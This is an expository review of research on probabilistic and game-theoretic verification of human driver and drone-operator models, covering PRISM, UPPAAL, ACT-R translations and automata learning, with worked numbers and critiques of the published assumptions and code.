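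- *Decision*: a driver in the right lane who gets too close to the car ahead decides to overtake, and a driver in the left lane with nobody in front decides to move back. Before changing lanes, the driver recalls the nearest car in the other lane and looks again, and gives up if a car is too close.

"Too close" refers to the *time headway*, the time the car would need to reach the present position of the car ahead. At 25 m/s, a 50-metre gap is a headway of 2 seconds. Headway also governs acceleration. At each step, the acceleration a changes by

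$\Delta a = k_{\text{car}}\,\Delta h + k_{\text{follow}}\,(h - h_{\text{follow}})\,\Delta t$

where h is the headway, $h_{\text{follow}}$ is the headway the driver wants, and the two k's are constants. The driver therefore slows down when the gap is shrinking or is already too short.

### Making the driver small enough to check

*Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) translates this driver into a Markov chain for PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. Eiras's Oxford master's thesis, *To Err is Human* (2018), gives the fullest account of the translation.

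Eiras simulated every lane change in advance and stored the results in a table of 34,400 rows. The obvious alternative, dividing the road into small squares, would give the control step alone about 6.9 billion states for 10-centimetre squares on 500 metres of a two-lane road. In one of the simulations, the driver starts at 15 m/s, 20 metres behind a car travelling at the same speed. The lane change takes 6 seconds, covers 119 metres and ends at 23 m/s without a crash. In the Markov chain, the whole lane change is a single transition. A state records only the car's position, lane, speed and acceleration, the time, and whether control or decision comes next. The other car moves at a constant speed, so the time determines its position. None of the resulting driver models that Eiras examined had more than 700 states.

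Salvucci's driver overtakes whenever the headway falls below a threshold. Eiras replaced the threshold with a probability. A driver in the right lane with headway h moves left with probability

$P(\text{move left}) = e^{-\alpha h}$

and a driver who has overtaken moves back with a probability that grows with the distance to the overtaken car, at a rate set by a second number, β. Different values of α and β give three types of driver. Before any allowance for misjudged distances, the formulas give these probabilities at each decision:

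| Driver | α | Moves left at 2 s headway | Moves left at 1 s headway | β | Moves back when 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1,000 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Cautious | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The aggressive driver is the least likely to pull out. This driver stays close behind the other car for longer and then cuts back in sharply.

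PRISM first checked that every run ends in a crash or at the end of the road, which would expose mistakes in the translation. It then calculated the probabilities of crashing and of finishing within a given time. Across 100 random starting situations, aggressive drivers crashed most and finished fastest, while cautious drivers crashed least and finished slowest. This is little evidence of how people drive, because Eiras chose the curves to make the modelled drivers behave this way.

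### A crash every second time

In Eiras and colleagues' main example, the driver is travelling at 25 m/s, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 15 m/s. PRISM gives a crash probability of 0.489.

That can't be right for real drivers, who come up behind slower cars all the time. Even the UN regulation's simulated driver who can only brake would match the other car's speed after using up about 21 of the 50 metres. Eiras and colleagues attribute the high risk to human limits such as memory decay and distraction, but their Markov chain has no variable for either. They replaced the driver's memory with random errors in the perceived distance to the other car, because including it would have made the model too large.

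A likelier cause is weak or late braking. In the PRISM code in Eiras's thesis, the driver never brakes harder than 2 m/s², half the regulation's limit for a gentle fallback manoeuvre. Even braking this gently would avoid a crash here if the driver braked at once, because the gap would shrink by only 25 metres. So the modelled driver must be braking too late or crashing while changing lanes.

### Advice that drivers may ignore

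Eiras and colleagues also synthesised a driver assistance system. It can suggest changing lanes, staying in lane or slowing down, and it can make small corrections to the acceleration and steering. The driver's choices remain probabilistic while the system's are left undecided, so the model becomes a Markov decision process. PRISM searches for the *policy* (a rule for what the system should do in each state) that makes a crash least likely.

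The effect of a suggestion depends on the driver's compliance, γ, which runs from 0 for a driver who ignores all advice to 1 for one who always follows it. If a driver would change lanes with probability p anyway, a suggestion to change lanes raises this to

$\gamma + (1 - \gamma)\,p$

For the average driver at 2 seconds' headway and γ = 0.1, the probability goes from 0.30 to 0.37.

In the main example, the best policy cut the crash probability from 0.489 to 0.242. The thesis shows how much depends on compliance. These are approximate figures for an aggressive driver at 30 m/s, 50 metres behind a car at 22 m/s:

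| Assistance | Lowest crash probability |
|---|---|
| None (on a slightly shorter road) | 0.39 |
| Suggestions, always followed | 0 |
| Suggestions, γ = 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Suggestions, γ = 0.1, and acceleration control | 0.21 |
| The same with steering control | 0.14 |

So the same advice removes either all of the danger or about a quarter of it, depending on a number that Eiras assumed. The benefit of the acceleration control is also doubtful, because some of it may come from braking that a real driver would have done without help.

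Synthesis optimises whatever property the engineer supplies. A system that only minimised crashes might never let anyone overtake, so Eiras also calculated the trade-off between safety and arriving on time. Eiras then synthesised a malicious assistant, which raised the aggressive driver's crash probability from 0.39 to 0.53.

### Recording drivers in a simulator

Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, took their probabilities from recordings instead. Several people drove four courses in a simulator at about 60 miles per hour, producing more than an hour of data. A phone app prompted them to answer calls or text messages, and a Kinect camera tracked their arms. In the model, drivers are attentive if both hands are on the wheel and distracted if they are holding the phone or texting.

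A clustering program sorted the recordings into 50 kinds of road situation and, within each, three kinds of posture. For each of the resulting 150 groups, the steering over the next 1.2 seconds serves as the prediction. If most trajectories in a group stay in the right lane, some move to the left lane and a few leave the road, the shares of these three outcomes become the transition probabilities to three new states. The researchers join such steps together to model a longer stretch of road.

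The test road has a straight, a right turn, a left turn and another straight, with or without an obstacle before the first turn. Sadigh and colleagues checked the probability of leaving the road, and of finishing without swerving, without braking, or without leaving the right lane. They built separate models for three people. One of them often ended up in the left lane, and another rarely braked. All three were more likely to leave the road when distracted, by amounts that varied from person to person.

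These results assume that a driver stays either attentive or distracted for the whole manoeuvre. Sadigh and colleagues left changes of attention to future work. Neither their model nor Eiras's includes fatigue.

### When a probability is only known within a range

Because a share calculated from recordings is only an estimate, Sadigh and colleagues replace each set of transition probabilities with an *uncertainty set*, which contains every combination they consider compatible with the data. The result is a *convex Markov chain*. "Convex" means that every mixture of two combinations in an uncertainty set is also in that set.

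A small invented example has two states, "on the road" and "off the road". At each step, a driver on the road leaves it with probability p, and a driver who has left the road stays off it. The requirement is that the driver leaves the road within ten steps with probability at most 0.2:

$P_{\leq 0.2}\,[\,F^{\leq 10}\ \text{off the road}\,]$

The probability of leaving within ten steps is $1 - (1-p)^{10}$. Suppose the best estimate of p is 0.02, but the data only establish that it is between 0.01 and 0.03:

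| p | Leaves the road within ten steps | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | Met |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | Met |
| 0.03 | 0.26 | Not met |

The checker would report that the requirement holds if it were given the single number 0.02, but with the interval it must report that the requirement doesn't hold, because the true value might be 0.03. A guarantee has to cover every value in the interval, so only the worst one matters. For a requirement with a minimum, such as finishing safely with probability at least 0.9, the checker looks for the lowest probability instead.

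In this example the worst value is simply the top of the interval. With three or more possible next states, taking the top of every interval would usually give probabilities that add up to more than 1, so the checker has to decide where to put them. Suppose the driver may next be in any of these places:

| Next place | Chance of leaving the road from there | Interval | Best estimate | Worst case |
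|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the road | 1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Left lane | 0.3 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Right lane | 0.1 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The checker starts with the lowest value in each row, and these add up to 0.75. It adds as much as possible of the remaining 0.25 to the most dangerous place and the rest to the next most dangerous. The left lane gets only 0.25, although its interval goes up to 0.30, because no probability remains. The overall chance of leaving the road is 0.285, compared with 0.23 for the best estimates. A program can't try all the infinitely many combinations in an uncertainty set, but it can calculate the worst one directly this way. The algorithms that Sadigh and colleagues use run in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the model.

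Their intervals are less careful than they look. If the recorded share is $p_0$ and the confidence level is CL, the interval is

$[\,\text{CL} \times p_0,\ (2 - \text{CL}) \times p_0\,]$

The formula turns a share of 0.10 at 95 per cent confidence into an interval of 0.095 to 0.105, however many recordings there are. For 2 cases out of 20, an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.03 to 0.30. "Confidence" in the formula means trust in the measurements, so a higher level narrows the interval, whereas it would widen an ordinary confidence interval.

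Sadigh and colleagues prefer a second kind of set, which contains every combination of probabilities under which the recorded data would not be too unlikely. For recorded frequencies $h_i$ and possible probabilities $f_i$, the condition is

$\sum_i h_i \log f_i \geq \beta$

where a lower β (unrelated to Eiras's β) admits more combinations. In their tests, models without uncertainty sets gave results that Sadigh and colleagues considered too optimistic for assessing danger, and the intervals gave results that could be too pessimistic. The likelihood sets fell in between.

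### What theory and recordings can each miss

An hour of driving contains 3,000 separate stretches of 1.2 seconds, or 20 per group if they are spread evenly over 150 groups. An event that happens 5 per cent of the time would be missing from about 36 per cent of such groups ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). If an event never occurs in 20 recordings, the data are still compatible with a true probability of up to about 0.14. The interval formula gives it a probability of exactly zero, because any multiple of zero is zero.

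The likelihood condition is better here because an event with a recorded frequency of zero adds nothing to the sum, so the set can include combinations that give the event some probability. This works only if the model has a state for the event. For example, the model can account for a driver who drops the phone and reaches down for it only if the researchers thought to include a state for that.

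A theory can cover situations that nobody has recorded. Eiras's table of lane changes includes combinations of speed and distance that would be too dangerous to set up on a real road. But the probability that a driver reaches these combinations comes from assumed curves. The thesis used no real data, and Eiras and colleagues list validation against data as future work.

The original ACT-R driver has better support. Salvucci, Boer and Liu, in *Toward an Integrated Model of Driver Behavior in Cognitive Architecture*, compared an earlier version with people in a driving simulator and found that it predicted aspects of their steering, eye movements and decisions. These results may not hold for the Markov chain, which drops the driver's memory and replaces the rule for overtaking. A more recent ACT-R driver, *CogDriver*, makes errors and learns from experience, so it would be even harder to fit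 into a few hundred states.

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar choice in modelling other drivers on the road. Models built from rules are easier to interpret but don't represent the data well enough, while models learned from data can behave unrealistically, for example by colliding. The paper combines the two, and Eiras's driver could be improved in the same way, by taking the shape of the curve from the theory and α from recordings. The assumption would then also be easy to refute, because the "average" driver is wrong if drivers with a 2-second headway pull out far more or less often than 30 per cent of the time.

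Researchers still build Markov chains from user data. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses one to model how users' preferred level of autonomy changes as a driving scenario unfolds. Such a chain would not account for the car having alarmed its user a minute earlier unless the current state recorded it.

### Leaving some choices open

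Sometimes neither theory nor data provides a probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) shows how to leave such probabilities unspecified while still using the available ones. Its example is a pedestrian on a pavement trying to follow a path, avoid obstacles and pick up litter.

At each step the pedestrian goes left, straight on or right. For each of the three aims, a table gives the value of each move, depending on the direction and distance of the nearest relevant object. The model adds up the values, weighted by how much the pedestrian cares about each aim, and converts the totals $x_i$ into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

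$P(i) = \dfrac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/\tau}}$

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how much the pedestrian's choices vary. At a low temperature the pedestrian nearly always makes the best move, and at a high temperature all three moves are almost equally likely.

The gap appears when two obstacles are equally near. The tables take account of only one obstacle, and nothing in the theory determines which. In an example from the paper, the choice matters. The totals below are the published ones, and the probabilities are for τ = 0.5:

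| Obstacle the pedestrian attends to | Totals (left, straight, right) | Probabilities (left, straight, right) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.53, 0.66, 0.30 | 0.34, 0.44, 0.22 |
| Second | 0.53, 0.93, 0.42 | 0.25, 0.55, 0.20 |

Junges and colleagues treat the choice of obstacle as free, so the pedestrian becomes a Markov decision process. Once an obstacle is chosen, the move that follows is random, with the probabilities in the corresponding row. PRISM then calculates the highest and lowest probability of an outcome over all ways of making the free choices. In Eiras's Markov decision process, the free choices belonged to the machine, so the checker could choose them for safety. Here they represent ignorance about the person, so a guarantee must hold however they are made.

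This is closely related to the uncertainty sets. Allowing every mixture of the two rows would make a convex set, but it would not change the highest or lowest probability of reaching a goal, because a mixture gives a probability between those of the two rows. Junges and colleagues suggest using free choice for poorly supported table entries too, but they didn't try it.

On a 20-by-20 grid, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities was significant unless the pedestrian's behaviour was very variable. An analysis that picked just one of the obstacles would have missed this gap. The check also exposed faults in the pedestrian model. The modelled pedestrian walks in wavy lines, because the tables reward reaching points on the path but don't penalise detours. It also wanders off the edge of the grid quite often.

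Adding a robot that must reach its own goal turns the model into a game. The robot chooses its moves, an opponent makes the pedestrian's free choices, and chance decides the rest. Even on an 8-by-8 grid, this game had 16 million states and took 20 hours to build. To make the calculation feasible on a larger grid, Junges and colleagues let the free choices work in the robot's favour. The result is then no longer a guarantee, because it assumes that the pedestrian's unexplained behaviour always helps the robot.

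The same approach would suit the lane-changing driver. An engineer who doesn't know whether the driver is aggressive or cautious could leave the type open, letting the probability of pulling out at 2 seconds' headway range from 0.14 to 0.45. The probability that the driver follows advice could also be a range. The checker would then find the worst case within those ranges, but it might use a different type at each step and so combine the worst behavior of several drivers. To prevent this, the engineer would have to fix the type at the start of each run and compare the results for each type.

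## Keeping a safe headway: a driver model learned from a cognitive simulation

Eiras decided by hand which parts of the ACT-R driver to keep in the Markov chain, and had to drop the driver's memory. Hajnorouzi and colleagues leave this work to a learning program. Their 2025 study concerns a driver following another car on a single-lane road, and their method has five steps:

1. Simulate the driver in ACT-R.
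2. Use a learning algorithm called L* to present traffic situations to the simulated driver and record the responses.
3. Build a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states, that gives the same responses.
4. Synthesise a controller that wins a safety game against this automaton.
5. Run the controller with the full simulation. If it fails, add the failed run to the learner's data and repeat from step 2.

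The learner chooses which situations to try, so it can seek out dangerous ones that recordings of real drivers might lack.

### The simulated driver

The driver chooses only the car's acceleration, using an adapted version of Salvucci's rule. As before, the first term depends on the change in time headway and the second on its difference from the headway the driver wants. For example, let the constants in these terms be 3 and 1 and the desired headway be 1.5 seconds. If the headway falls from 1.6 to 1.4 seconds in half a second, the change in acceleration is 3 × (−0.2) + 1 × (−0.1) × 0.5 = −0.65. Of this, −0.6 comes from the gap closing and only −0.05 from its being too short.

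The learner works with a coarser version. Its inputs are four headway levels (the paper does not give their boundaries), and its outputs are the chosen acceleration and the list of ACT-R rules the driver used to choose it.

### How responses become states

L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, keeps an *observation table*. Each row stands for a sequence of inputs that the driver has already received, and each column for one or more further inputs. These are five of the published rows, with the rule lists shortened:

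| Headway levels so far | Response to level 1 | Response to level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, new decision | 0, new decision |
| 1 | 0, no retrieval | 2, new decision |
| 2 | −3, new decision | 0, no retrieval |
| 1, 2 | 2, new decision | 2, no retrieval |
| 2, 1 | −3, no retrieval | −1, new decision |

To make a new decision, the driver looks at the car ahead, reads and encodes the headway, retrieves something from memory and decides. A rule labelled "n_ret", which probably means "no retrieval", replaces the last two steps. In the published rows, this rule appears whenever the level is the same as before, and the driver then keeps the previous acceleration.

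The learner assigns two input sequences to the same state if their rows are identical, because the driver then seems to respond the same way after either. All five rows here differ, so there are five states. If the row for "2, 2" matched the row for "2", a second 2 would lead back to the same state.

Before building an automaton, the learner checks the table for two properties. First, adding one input to any sequence that represents a state must produce a row that matches an existing state. If it doesn't, the learner adds a new state. Second, sequences with identical rows must still have identical rows after the same input is added to each. If they don't, the learner adds a column that distinguishes them.

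The finished automaton has 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway level. It is a *Mealy machine*, so its output depends on both its state and the latest input.

Level 1 is presumably the shorter headway, because a driver who starts at level 2 brakes at −3 when the level falls to 1, and a driver who starts at level 1 accelerates at 2 when it rises to 2. But in one entry, after "1, 2", the driver keeps accelerating at 2 when the level falls back to 1. A safety analysis needs to find drivers who speed up as the gap closes, but the published rows don't show whether this is a stable habit of the simulated driver or an accident of one run.

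### Testing the learner's guess

In theory, L* also needs a teacher who can say whether the automaton is correct. Nobody can do that for an ACT-R model, so Hajnorouzi and colleagues feed random input sequences to both the automaton and the simulation. Any sequence that produces different outputs is a counterexample, which the learner uses to correct the table. Learning stops when the tests find no more differences.

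Random tests can miss errors that appear only after a particular history. With four headway levels, there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible six-step sequences, so if a difference appears after only one of them, a thousand random six-step tests would miss it about 78 per cent of the time. Random sequences also differ from ordinary driving, in which headway usually changes gradually. If all four levels are equally likely at each step, only about 2 per cent of ten-step sequences change by at most one level at a time.

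ACT-R models can include random variation, so the same headways may produce braking in one run and acceleration in another. The learned automaton is deterministic and can represent only one of these responses, and neither more testing nor more states would change that. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest nondeterministic or probabilistic learning algorithms, which would also let one automaton represent several kinds of driver.

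Automata learning does not always weaken a guarantee in this way. In *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs*, Neider and Topcu (2016) start with a game whose rules are known and learn which positions are winning. The learner's mistakes don't change what the opponent can do, and a teacher corrects them until the learner can derive a satisfactory controller. In *Learning system abstractions for human operators*, Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2011) learn a simplified model of the machine for its human operator. Hajnorouzi and colleagues instead learn a model of the opponent, so the game leaves out any opponent behaviour that the learner misses.

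### Translating the driver instead

The alternative is to translate ACT-R directly into a form that a model checker can search. *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models* (Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, 2019) does this with *timed automata*, which are state machines with clocks. Each rule and each item in memory has its own automaton, and other automata represent the parts of ACT-R that select rules and retrieve memories. When several rules or memories fit, the automata leave the choice open, so the check covers every option.

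The main example is a model that adds two numbers by counting. With 1,000 items in memory and the largest possible addition, the checker searched 29,931 states in about four minutes. Checking a published model of spatial reasoning with about 40 rules took 0.146 seconds and showed that the model never gets stuck before finishing its task.

A translation includes every run the translated rules allow, whereas a learned automaton is based only on the runs the learner tried. But Langenfeld and colleagues translated the rules by hand and assumed perfect memory, which removes one of the main reasons for using ACT-R. They note that a small change would add occasional forgetting. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2017) translates an abstract version of ACT-R into Constraint Handling Rules, a rule-based programming language. The translation is sound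 and complete, so it allows exactly the same behaviour as the abstract version.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues chose to learn the driver model because synthesis is harder than checking. They argue that current synthesis algorithms can't handle a timed-automata translation of a full ACT-R model, and that such a translation can't express ACT-R's random choices. The second point is no reason to prefer their own automaton, which has no random choices either.

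### The game and the three modes

The game combines the learned driver with models of the two cars, sensor errors, a scheduler and the controller. UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, searches for a strategy for the controller. According to UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, it returns either a strategy that achieves the objective or the answer that none exists. A program can solve a safety game by working backwards from the unsafe states. It marks all of them as lost, then marks every state from which the other side can force the game into a lost one, and repeats the second step until nothing changes. The controller can win if the starting state is still unmarked.

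The controller monitors the headway and the time to collision, looking one or two steps ahead. It has three modes:

| Mode | When it applies | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Both values are above their warning thresholds | Applies the driver's acceleration |
| Advisory | A value is below its warning threshold but neither is below its minimum | Gives a hint to check the headway again |
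| Intervention | A value is below its minimum | Brakes, keeping the acceleration between −3 and −1 |

The paper leaves the warning and minimum thresholds as symbols and gives only examples of acceptable values, a headway of at least 1.5 seconds and a time to collision of at least 2 seconds. The controller needs both measures. At 20 m/s, a gap of 32 metres is a headway of 1.6 seconds, which is acceptable. But if the car ahead has slowed to 3 m/s, the time to collision is 1.9 seconds, which is too short.

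The hint may have no effect on the learned driver. The automaton has 13 states and four headway levels, which account for all 52 of its transitions, so it has no separate response to a hint. If the hint only makes the driver read the headway again, and the level hasn't changed, the pattern in the observation table implies that the driver will keep the same acceleration. Real drivers might brake, look up from a phone or ignore the hint, and these differences are the main reason to model the driver.

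The braking limits create a problem for real drivers too. No response in the published rows is below −3, so the lower limit of −3 never affects them. But as written, the limit would weaken the braking of a driver who pressed the pedal harder than that in an emergency.

UPPAAL solves the game for this objective, where $x_F$ and $x_L$ are the positions of the follower and the leader:

$\mathrm{A}\,[\,\neg(x_F \geq x_L)\ \mathrm{W}\ (x_F \geq \text{destination})\,]$

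W means "weak until", so the follower must stay behind the leader until it reaches the destination, or forever if it never does. A follower that stopped for good would satisfy this. Hajnorouzi and colleagues list arrival as a separate goal, but they write it with an operator that UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* calls "possibly", which requires only that the car arrive in at least one run.

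The headway thresholds trigger the controller's actions, but the formula doesn't include headway, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the car keeps to those thresholds. The formula also leaves out the length of the cars. If both positions refer to front bumpers, a follower whose position is one metre behind the leader's has already crashed into the leader but still satisfies the property.

The opponent has little freedom in this game. The lead car follows a preset speed profile, and the learned driver has exactly one response to each headway level in each state, so sensor errors are the main source of uncertainty. In Li and colleagues' game, by contrast, the other cars could make any legal move. The strategy is supposed to work for all admissible human behaviour, which in this study is the behaviour of one simulated driver.

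The model also simplifies timing. L* learned the order of the driver's responses but not how long they take, so Hajnorouzi and colleagues added the times by hand, using ACT-R's standard cycle of 50 milliseconds. A single response in the observation table involves four or five rules, which would take at least 200 to 250 milliseconds at one rule per cycle. If the game allows only 50 milliseconds for the whole response, its driver reacts several times faster than the simulated one. At 30 m/s, the car travels about 5 metres during the simulated driver's extra reaction time.

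### A stretch of the published trace

Hajnorouzi and colleagues publish seven moments from a simulation with the controller running. These are the first three:

| Leader's position | Follower's position | Mode | Driver's choice | Acceleration applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | 158 | Intervention | 2 | −1 |
| 180 | 165 | Nominal, then Advisory | −3 | 1 |
| 188 | 175 | Nominal | −1 | −1 |

In the first row, the driver is 14 units behind the leader and wants to accelerate. The controller brakes instead, and the gap grows to 15. In the second row, the driver wants to brake hard, the controller gives a hint, and the car accelerates, which shrinks the gap to 13. The 1 in this row may be the driver's revised choice, but that would mean the driver switched from braking to accelerating because of the hint. In the third row, the controller applies the driver's choice, as it should in Nominal mode.

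Two later rows are also in Nominal mode, but the car accelerates at 1 although the driver has chosen −2 in one and 0 in the other. This contradicts the stated policy, unless the columns record slightly different moments. The rows can't all come from one continuous run, because the follower's position drops from 200 to 198. The follower stays at least 12 units behind the leader in all seven rows, which is consistent with the safety property, but the rows are poor evidence that the controller follows its own rules.

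### What the controller can't see

UPPAAL's strategy chooses an action for each state of the whole game, which includes the driver's state. The driver's state matters because, in the observation table, the driver's response depends on past headways as well as the present one. If the headway has been at level 2 from the start, the driver will brake at −3 when it falls to level 1. If it was at level 1 before rising to level 2, the driver will accelerate at 2 when it falls back to level 1.

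The learned driver is deterministic, so a controller could tell these two cases apart by remembering earlier headways. A real driver's next action may depend on whether they are paying attention, which earlier headways don't reveal. Hajnorouzi and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a controller knows the driver's full cognitive state, because it can only infer part of that state from signs such as gaze, facial expression or neurophysiological signals, which are often weak. They therefore want engineers to choose the sensors and the driver model's level of detail together. If the model distinguishes states that the sensors can't, engineers may end up with a strategy that no car could carry out.

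### From the learned driver to real ones

Winning the game proves a guarantee that is conditional on H, here the learned 13-state automaton of the driver, and on the assumptions about timing, sensors and the leader.

A controller that won the game against the automaton must still be tested in the full simulation, where it can fail because the simulated driver may do things that the automaton leaves out. For example, the controller might give a hint because the automaton would brake next, but the full ACT-R driver forgets the headway and keeps accelerating. The learner would receive this run as a counterexample and correct the automaton, and UPPAAL would look for a new strategy against it. Even 300 runs without a failure would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent per run.

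In an earlier paper from the group, *What Level of Power Should We Give an Automation?* (2024), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and colleagues warn that an incomplete driver model can make the synthesis result unsound, and acknowledge that the cycle of correction may never end. They propose learning from many simulated drivers, with different parameters and from different cognitive theories. The 2025 study used one driver model and did not run the refinement loop.

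Hajnorouzi and colleagues collected no evidence from human drivers, which they would need to show that the system is safe with people. They rely on earlier validation of the ACT-R driver model, but they modified that model, and how people steer and change lanes is weak evidence of how they respond to a hint. People also adapt to automation. Someone who learns that the car will brake for them may start following more closely, which a model of an unassisted driver would not predict.

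An easy additional check would be to replace the learned driver with one who may choose any acceleration at any moment. If the controller can still guarantee the safety property, its power to override the driver is enough, and errors in the learned model could cause unnecessary interventions but not a safety violation. If it cannot, safety depends on the driver's habits, and researchers can find a habit to test in a driving simulator from the failing run.

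## Drone surveillance: an operator whose performance declines

The learned driver model doesn't account for fatigue, since its 13 states reflect recent headways rather than hours at the wheel. In *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016), Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues model a remote operator whose performance does decline. The operator works the camera of a drone that mostly flies itself. They first described the model in a conference paper, *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (2015), which is the source of the details and results below.

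### The operator's parameters

The drone patrols a road network with six waypoints, w1 to w6. Parts of the map are restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone. At each waypoint the operator steers the camera. If the image is bad, the drone circles and the operator tries again. The operator also chooses the next road at the checkpoints w2, w5 and w6, while the drone chooses it at the other waypoints.

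The probability of a good image depends on three things:

- *Proficiency* is the operator's accuracy when fresh. It has one value for low workload, $p_l(0)$, and a lower one for high workload, $p_h(0)$.
- *Workload* is low or high with probability 0.5 each, and the model draws it again for every image.
- *Fatigue* sets in after T images and multiplies both accuracies by a factor f.

For low workload, the accuracy after k images is therefore

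$p_l(k) = \begin{cases} p_l(0) & \text{if } k < T \\ f \cdot p_l(0) & \text{if } k \geq T \end{cases}$

and the formula for high workload has the same form.

Typical values are 0.9 and 0.8 for the two accuracies, T = 10 and f = 0.7. Averaged over workload, the accuracy is 0.85 for a fresh operator and 0.595 for a tired one, so a fresh operator needs 1.18 attempts on average to get a good image and a tired one needs 1.68. Each extra attempt takes 10 time units, while a flight between neighbouring points on the map takes 60. Fatigue therefore adds about 5 time units per waypoint, less than a tenth of the time one flight takes.

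Fatigue has a small effect partly because the modelled operator always recognises a bad image. It wastes time but never makes the operator accept a useless image and send the drone on, which seems the more serious risk in surveillance. The image count also never goes down, so rest does not help this operator.

### Known probabilities: a Markov decision process

The operator and the drone start as separate models. The drone model has 63 states: six waypoints, eight angles of approach to each, and nine points along the roads. The two models change state together when the drone circles or flies on, and separately otherwise. The combined model has around 60,000 states.

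In the first version, every choice the operator makes has a known probability, including the choice of road at a checkpoint. Only the drone's choices are left open, so the combined model of operator and drone is a Markov decision process, and PRISM can search for the best flight plan.

The best plan depends on the operator. To visit w1, w2 and w6 with as little fuel as possible, the drone makes eight flights if the operator always avoids restricted zones. If the operator picks the risky roads, the drone makes five flights, one of them into a restricted zone.

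Feng and colleagues also calculated trade-offs between speed and risk. With the typical values above, the fastest plan takes about 400 time units and enters restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones completely takes at least 1,040 time units. Varying the operator's choice of roads changed these results most. Fatigue seemed to matter less than proficiency, which is unsurprising because a mission with three waypoints may end before the operator has processed ten images.

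### Unknown choices: a game

It may be hard to estimate how likely an operator is to choose each road, and an operator may redirect the drone for unforeseen reasons. If the Markov decision process left these choices open, the search for a flight plan would make them to suit the drone. Feng and colleagues therefore turn the model into a *stochastic two-player game* between drone and operator, like the one between the robot and the pedestrian. The workload and the quality of each image remain random. A flight plan must now work whichever roads the operator picks, though the researchers don't think operators are hostile.

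However, if the game assumed nothing about the operator, the operator could send the drone in circles forever. The game therefore includes a *delegation probability*, p, which is the probability that the operator lets the drone choose the next road. Training records could show how often operators do this.

The map and code in PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* make it possible to work out the effect of p by hand. The quickest way to visit w1, w2 and w6 takes five flights, or 300 time units. Whenever a worst-case operator refuses to delegate at w2, the drone loses two flights going down the wrong road and coming back. The average number of refusals is (1 − p)/p, so the expected flying time is

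$300 + 120 \times \dfrac{1-p}{p}$

This gives 420 time units for p = 0.5 and 1,380 for p = 0.1. Feng and colleagues report about 3,500 for an operator who never delegates, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the map. Such an operator could keep sending the drone back and forth between w2 and w5 without it ever reaching w6, so the worst case should be infinite.

Wiltsche (2015), in *Assume-Guarantee Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games*, analysed the game again and concluded that the operator's accuracy changes the mission time by at most 10 per cent, while delegation matters more. The formula supports the point about delegation, but the 10 per cent figure is doubtful. In the posted code for the game, both outcomes for a tired operator under high workload are "good", so the operator makes no mistakes in the state where accuracy should be lowest. In a rough calculation with p = 0.5,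 T = 2 and f = 0.7, lowering the operator's accuracies from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.1 lengthens the fastest mission by about 9 per cent with the error and about 55 per cent without it. The published figure therefore seems to result from the error. The code for the Markov decision process does not contain it.

Feng and colleagues also describe the *admissible operating region*, a compromise between known probabilities and unknown choices. It is an uncertainty set for the operator's choice of road, like those for the drivers recorded in a simulator. For three roads, all the possible probability distributions form a triangle. The game allows any point in the triangle, the Markov decision process allows only one, and the admissible operating region, a smaller triangle inside, allows some variation. An engineer can find the corner that hurts the mission most, then collect data on whether operators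 ever behave that way. This is a sensible way to decide what to measure, although the researchers illustrate it only with a hypothetical checkpoint.

### How many images to refer

In the drone study, the operator handles every image. Fatigue matters more directly when the automation can either classify an image itself or refer it to a person.

Suppose a drone has taken 100 images, of which 20 are hard, 30 medium and 50 easy. Its software is right 60 per cent of the time on hard images, 85 per cent on medium ones and 98 per cent on easy ones. The operator is right 95 per cent of the time for the first n images and 80 per cent after that, whatever the difficulty. The operator is therefore more accurate than the software on hard images even when tired, but on medium images only when fresh. The software is always more accurate on easy images.

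| Images before fatigue (n) | Best number to refer | Expected correct | Expected correct if the drone refers 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 93.5 | 92.0 |
| 30 | 30 | 94.5 | 93.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| 50 or more | 50 | 96.5 | 96.5 |

The last column shows the result if the designer ignores fatigue. At n = 10, the 30 extra referrals make the result worse because a tired operator takes over from software that performs better.

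The best number changes with n only when n is between 20 and 50, so it is the same whether n is 5 or 15. If n is uncertain, it is worth referring a medium image when the chance that the operator is still fresh exceeds one third, because referring it gains 0.10 correct answers on average if the operator is fresh and loses 0.05 if not.

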